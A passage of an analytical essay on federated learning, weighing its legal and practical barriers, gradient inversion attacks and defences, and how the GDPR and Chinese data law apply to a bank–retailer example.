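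From 2022 to 2025, nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia tried to build a network for training language models on patient records to detect medical implants and side effects of drugs. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026) write in *Federated learning’s uncomfortable truth* that firewall settings alone took weeks. The partners spent months on a common model and code of conduct, because each institution needed a formal way to manage its risk and liability. Every site also needed staff who could run and debug the software.

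Law was another obstacle. They write that Europe has no legal framework for health data networks that cross several countries, and that national authorities interpret the GDPR differently. It was also unclear who would own a model trained on everyone's data.

Low uptake therefore only suggests that law is not the main barrier. The inference depends on hospitals having seen federated learning as clearly lawful, and the Nordic and Baltic partners had reason to doubt that it was. If other hospitals had the same doubts, law could still be the main barrier, and federated learning would have failed to remove it. Reviews of published papers also miss systems that companies run privately, although Yang counted only dozens of WeBank customers with live systems in 2021. A hospital with both a legal problem and a staffing problem will stay out even if federated learning solves the legal one.

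It would be more telling to compare networks that face the same law. The European Health Data & Evidence Network, which sends analyses to the data instead of collecting it, has brought more than 210 data sources in 30 countries into a common format. Peltonen and Chomutare attribute its success to years of investment in training, shared materials and regular meetings. Most of its members presumably face the same GDPR as the Nordic and Baltic hospitals, so the law cannot explain why one network grew so much larger than the other. However, the two had different aims and budgets, and training a language model requires more from each site than running a statistical query.

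### Laws that are meant to open data

Legislators can also require organisations to share data. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders to make health data available for research and certain other purposes. Applicants will need a permit from a public body and will work with the data in a secure environment. Most of these duties apply from March 2029, so there is no evidence yet of how much data the regulation will make available. Peltonen and Chomutare expect more legal clarity but worry that the system could reinforce centralised silos.

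The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR are a less certain route, because the compromise text reported in June 2026 dropped the two changes that mattered most for AI training.

China has gone further in treating data as something to trade. The "Data Twenty" measures of December 2022 classify data as a factor of production, like land or labour. They also separate the right to hold data from the rights to process it and to sell products made from it, so a company could sell the use of its data without giving up control. A later plan, "Data Elements ×", covers 2024 to 2026, and another sets a goal of more than 100 "trusted data spaces" (shared systems for exchanging data under agreed rules) by 2028. Liu and colleagues write that the government wants organisations to be able to supply, move and use data well, and they present privacy computing as a key technology for this.

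These policies do not repeal the PIPL's consent rules, but they mean that Chinese companies now face official pressure to share data as well as legal limits on sharing it. Yang's 2019 account leaves out this pressure. If companies still do not share data, secrecy, cost and incompatible platforms become more likely explanations.

### The downturn that did not come

The fifth premise was wrong as a forecast about AI in general. The slump in AI that Yang and colleagues raised as a possibility in 2019 did not happen. AI advanced far more quickly in the next seven years than it had before, while the GDPR stayed in force and China added a stricter law. The biggest advances came from general-purpose models, which developers trained on huge amounts of text and code that they could gather in one place, and later on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. This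 training did not require banks to share their customers' records.

The narrower claim, that hospitals, banks and companies lose something when each trains only on its own data, has held up better. In a review of articles up to March 2024, Diniz and colleagues found that decentralised training beat single-site training in 83% of accuracy comparisons. Where it lifted a model over the threshold for clinical use, the median gains ranged from 7.6 to 27 percentage points. Those gains are large for a hospital with too few patients to train a good model alone. But the comparison is with models trained on one site's data. A hospital in late 2026 could instead adapt a far stronger general model to its own patients, and it is still unclear how much other hospitals' records would add.

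## Does federated learning protect privacy and satisfy the law?

In federated learning the records stay where they are, but participants still have to send out numbers calculated from them. Whether those numbers legally count as personal data depends partly on the technical question of how much a recipient can learn about a person from them.

### How an update can reveal a record

Customer U2 in Yang's example has three figures in the retailer's table: 4, 50 and 550. Suppose that one company holds both these figures and the outcome, trains a shared linear model on U2 alone, and sends the gradient to a server. As before, the model predicts 0.8, the true outcome is 1 and the error is −0.2, so the gradient is (−0.8, −10, −110). Most linear models also have a bias, a constant that is part of every prediction. Its gradient is the error times 1, or −0.2. The server can divide the first gradient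 by the second:

(−0.8, −10, −110) ÷ −0.2 = (4, 50, 550)

This is U2's record. The server also has the parameters it sent out, so it can calculate the prediction of 0.8 and subtract the error to get the outcome, which was 1, or "yes".

If the company trains on two customers at once, the division gives a blend of their figures. For example, if it adds U3, whose figures are 2, 35 and 520, and the error for U3 is −0.3, the gradients add up to (−1.4, −20.5, −266) and −0.5. Dividing them gives (2.8, 41, 532), which matches neither customer.

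Neural networks can leak more than this. Their first layer usually contains many units, called neurons, and in a common design each neuron responds to only some of the records. The server therefore receives a different blend of records from each neuron, and if a neuron responds to only one record, the server can recover that record exactly.

An attacker who cannot recover the data by division can try to guess it. In the usual form of gradient inversion, the attacker starts with random data, calculates the gradient it would produce, and keeps adjusting the data until that gradient matches the real one. According to the literature review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have extended such attacks to large batches, text, and information that builds up over several rounds.

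### Whether the attacks work under realistic conditions

Baochun Li's group at the University of Toronto doubts that these attacks are much of a threat in practice. In *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, Wang, Hugh and Li point out that participants in real systems normally train for many steps before they send an update. A company that goes through 2,048 records five times in batches of 32 takes 320 steps, and the server sees only the total change. Real systems also tend to start from a pretrained model, whose gradients carry less information about new data. The code for several well-known attacks instead used untrained models with an unusually wide spread of starting values, which made the models leak more. When Wang and colleagues attacked a model with ordinary starting values, the recovered photographs were very noisy, and with a pretrained model they were hardly recognisable.

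Recent surveys mostly agree with Li's group. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2025 survey, describes the attacks as effective under ideal settings but little studied against practical systems. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) cites three other reviews that found the attacks much more limited in realistic settings than the early demonstrations implied.

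Valadi and colleagues' own tests favoured the attacker, who received the gradient of a single image and already knew its label. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern image-recognition models. It recovered nothing useful from three models that locate objects in photographs when they were trained in the normal way. But small design choices mattered a great deal. The attack succeeded on one version of a network and failed on another of equal size that differed only in the order of operations inside each block. Most of the authors work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software.

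Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion about images. They surveyed how people use federated learning, found that typical batches contain 16 to 64 examples, and tested their attack on batches of up to 64 general and medical images, with both new and pretrained models. The attack matches only the largest gradient values, because the small ones mostly add noise. They report high-fidelity reconstructions even though the server followed the rules and had no extra information about the participants' data.

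These results are hard to reconcile completely because the models and attacks differ, and Valadi and colleagues' comparison shows how much can depend on one detail. A hospital that wants to know whether its updates are safe probably has to test its own system.

All of this concerns images, whereas banks and retailers mostly hold tables. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, tested an attack on tables of income data from a US census survey. A dishonest server gives many neurons the same weights but different thresholds, so each neuron responds only to records that score above its threshold. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from the next leaves only the contribution of records that score between the two thresholds. In later rounds the server divides the occupied gaps further, using an algebraic check to detect when it has isolated a record.

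The participant in this test trained on 2,048 records in a single step. The attack recovered all of them within 11 rounds, with no false records, and the attacker could confirm every one by round 12. The best earlier attack took 20 rounds, even with information a real attacker would not have.

That result is serious for the kind of data Yang wants to connect, but the attack requires a dishonest server and a participant that accepts the altered model without checking it. Valadi and colleagues argue that participants can detect such tampering. Diana and colleagues also say that their attack's performance against privacy defences is largely unexplored.

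### Defences and what they cost

Large batches and many local steps make an attack harder, but neither guarantees that it will fail. Secure aggregation goes further by hiding each participant's update from the server. Suppose one company's gradient for a parameter is −0.8 and another's is −0.6. They privately agree on a random number, say 5, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 4.2 and −5.6. It can't work out either company's gradient from these numbers, but it can add them to get the correct total of −1.4.

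This works better with many participants. If only two take part and both see the total, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Fan and colleagues also note that a dishonest server can send out parameters that suppress the gradients of everyone except one target, so that the "total" comes from that target.

Homomorphic encryption similarly lets the server add up updates it cannot read. Both methods protect the updates, but neither protects the finished model, because the participants need to use it. An attacker may be able to use the model to test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, a positive result reveals that person's diagnosis. Some models also memorise parts of their training data, which an attacker can extract.

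Differential privacy can protect the finished model as well as the updates. It adds enough random noise that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but needs more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. In RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the UK's data protection regulator recommends combining federated learning with such methods, because federated learning alone does not stop personal information from leaking through the model's output.

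### Yang's answer to the problem of leakage

In their 2019 paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the pioneering systems exposed parameter updates with "no security guarantee", and that the gradients could reveal important information. They therefore had participants disguise their updates. Their proofs assume an honest-but-curious adversary, so they don't cover the cheating server in Diana and colleagues' test.

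The 2019 paper also describes how a company could cheat in the vertical form. The retailer could replace its data with zeros for everyone except one customer to learn the bank's intermediate figure for that person. Yang and colleagues reply that the retailer still wouldn't learn the bank's underlying data, and that the false input would distort the next round and alert the bank, which would stop training. The risk of detection is a reasonable deterrent, but the bank would notice only after the figure had leaked.

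By 2022 Yang was writing about leakage as something to trade against other goals. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No Free Lunch Theorem for Security and Utility in Federated Learning*, a paper Yang co-wrote, proved that

*C*₁ ≤ *p* + *C*₂*u*

where *p* is the privacy leakage and *u* is the usefulness, such as accuracy, that the model loses because of the protection. To measure *p*, they compare what an attacker believes about a participant's data before and after seeing the protected updates. The measure is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, averaged over the participants. If the updates reveal nothing, *p* is zero. *C*₁ is the same measure for unprotected updates, and *C*₂ depends on the task, the data and the method of protection.

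Suppose *C*₁ is 0.3 and *C*₂ is 2. To reduce leakage to 0.1, the participants must accept a loss of at least (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.1. If they accept no loss, leakage stays at 0.3 or more, so the protection achieves nothing.

The theorem covers horizontal federated learning with participants that follow the procedure. It also assumes that the protected model does not too often end up with settings almost as good as the best ones, which excludes tasks where many different settings work about equally well. This assumption may not fit large neural networks. The theorem also gives only a minimum for the unavoidable loss, which may be too small to matter where *C*₁ is small.

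It also leaves out time, and the main drawback of encryption is how long it takes. Zhang and colleagues write that homomorphic encryption takes too much computation to apply readily to networks with billions of parameters. In *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022), a follow-up that Yang also co-wrote, Zhang, Kang and colleagues add lost efficiency as a third term. They also include the vertical form, where the attacker is the company that lacks the outcomes and tries to discover them. They conclude that in certain scenarios no method can be excellent on privacy, accuracy and efficiency at once. This is more cautious than Yang's claim in 2020 that WeBank researchers had found a complete defence against reconstruction.

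### Updates and models under European law

The follow-up paper makes less cautious claims about the law. It states that the GDPR does not allow a company to disclose its data to others, and that federated learning complies because the parties share no private data. But the GDPR's duties depend on whether personal data is processed, which can happen even when no raw data moves.

*Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a joint report by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS) and the Spanish regulator (AEPD), finds that personal data may be present in local training, in the exchange of updates, and in the models themselves. Training on personal data needs a valid legal basis even if the data never leaves the organisation that holds it. For updates and models, the report recommends a case-by-case assessment and warns against assuming that either is anonymous. It describes reconstructing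 personal data from them as difficult and, in most cases, perhaps impossible.

The report, which is not a statement of EDPS policy, is favourable on the whole. It says federated learning helps with data minimisation, because the parties exchange less data, and makes it unlikely that one breach would expose all the training data. But the method doesn't reduce how much data each participant uses locally, and participants have to assess the local models they exchange as well as the final one.

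For finished models, the main guidance is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. According to the EDPB (2025), national authorities must take "utmost account" of it. Under the opinion, a model can be anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people in its training data or obtain their data by querying it. The opinion also covers whether unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful. One participant without a legal basis could therefore create a problem for the whole federation.

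In September 2025, in EDPS v SRB, the EU Court of Justice made the test for when coded data counts as personal data more flexible. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors with codes in place of names. The court held that such data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it, because that depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people. But it also held that the board's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data must be judged from the board's position when it collected the data, and the board could identify them. The case arose under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data.

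This reasoning should help federated learning. A server that receives only an encrypted total may be unable to identify anyone. Even a server that reconstructs (4, 50, 550) has no name to attach to it, although a longer record with an age, a postcode and an income might well identify one person. The company that sends the update still has to tell its customers about the recipient if the update is personal data for the company itself.

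Uncertainty about the status of updates can hold back a project, as happened with a Swedish pilot. According to Valadi and colleagues, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish regulator concluded that an attacker might be able to extract sensitive information from the local models, though not easily, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to the technology, provided organisations assess the risks.

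### What lawyers conclude

The most favourable legal analysis is *Can Federated Learning Solve AI's Data Privacy Problem?* by Chik and Gamper (2025) of Singapore Management University. They argue that training a model does not in itself reveal anything about a person, and that only applying the model to a particular case does. On their reading of the GDPR, training does not infringe anyone's rights if the data is secure against other uses. A federated project's compliance would then depend largely on security, and federated learning would be an effective aid to compliance.

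This is a proposed interpretation of the GDPR that regulators have not adopted. The EDPS and AEPD require a legal basis for local training whether or not the data is secure. The reconstruction attacks also weaken the premise, since an unprotected update can reveal a record before anyone applies the model. Chik and Gamper themselves doubt that federated learning will make much more data available, partly because the law is unclear, and they suggest a licensing scheme for it.

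Sun (2023), of Tsinghua University's law school, reaches a more modest conclusion under Chinese law in *Data security and utilization compliance path under the federated learning framework*. In Sun's view, federated learning is a workable way to reduce the risk of breaking the rules on personal information, but participants still have duties under those rules, and each one's responsibility depends on its role. Sun also thinks the method leaves problems with data quality, fairness and transparency. Sun's conclusion is probably the safest summary of European law too.

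### The bank and the retailer again

In Yang's vertical example, the legal position changes from one step to the next:

| Step | What leaves a company | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Matching customers | The fact that U1 to U4 use both companies | Personal data |
| Training on its own records | Nothing | Processing of personal data |
| Exchanging scores and gradients | Encrypted or masked numbers | Depends on what the recipient can learn |
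| Scoring a customer | The retailer's partial score | Personal data |
| Keeping the finished model | Nothing, as each company keeps its own parameters | Depends on whether anyone can extract personal data |

The matching step tells each company which of its customers also use the other, which is easy to overlook because the step uses encryption. EDPS v SRB doesn't help the companies here, because both already know who U2 is. The same applies to the partial score that the bank later receives. In both cases, one company gives another a new fact about a named customer, even though no raw data moves.

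In the EU, both companies therefore need a legal basis for matching, training and scoring. They would probably rely on legitimate interests, and the encryption would help their case. Purpose limitation also applies. If the companies decide together why and how to train the model, they are joint controllers and must agree on who informs customers and who answers their requests. The third party that holds the key also needs a defined role.

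Chinese law does not accept legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing personal information, so the companies would probably need consent for the training. They would probably also need separate consent for matching and scoring, because these steps provide personal information to another organisation. Encryption makes a leak less likely but does not replace the customer's consent.
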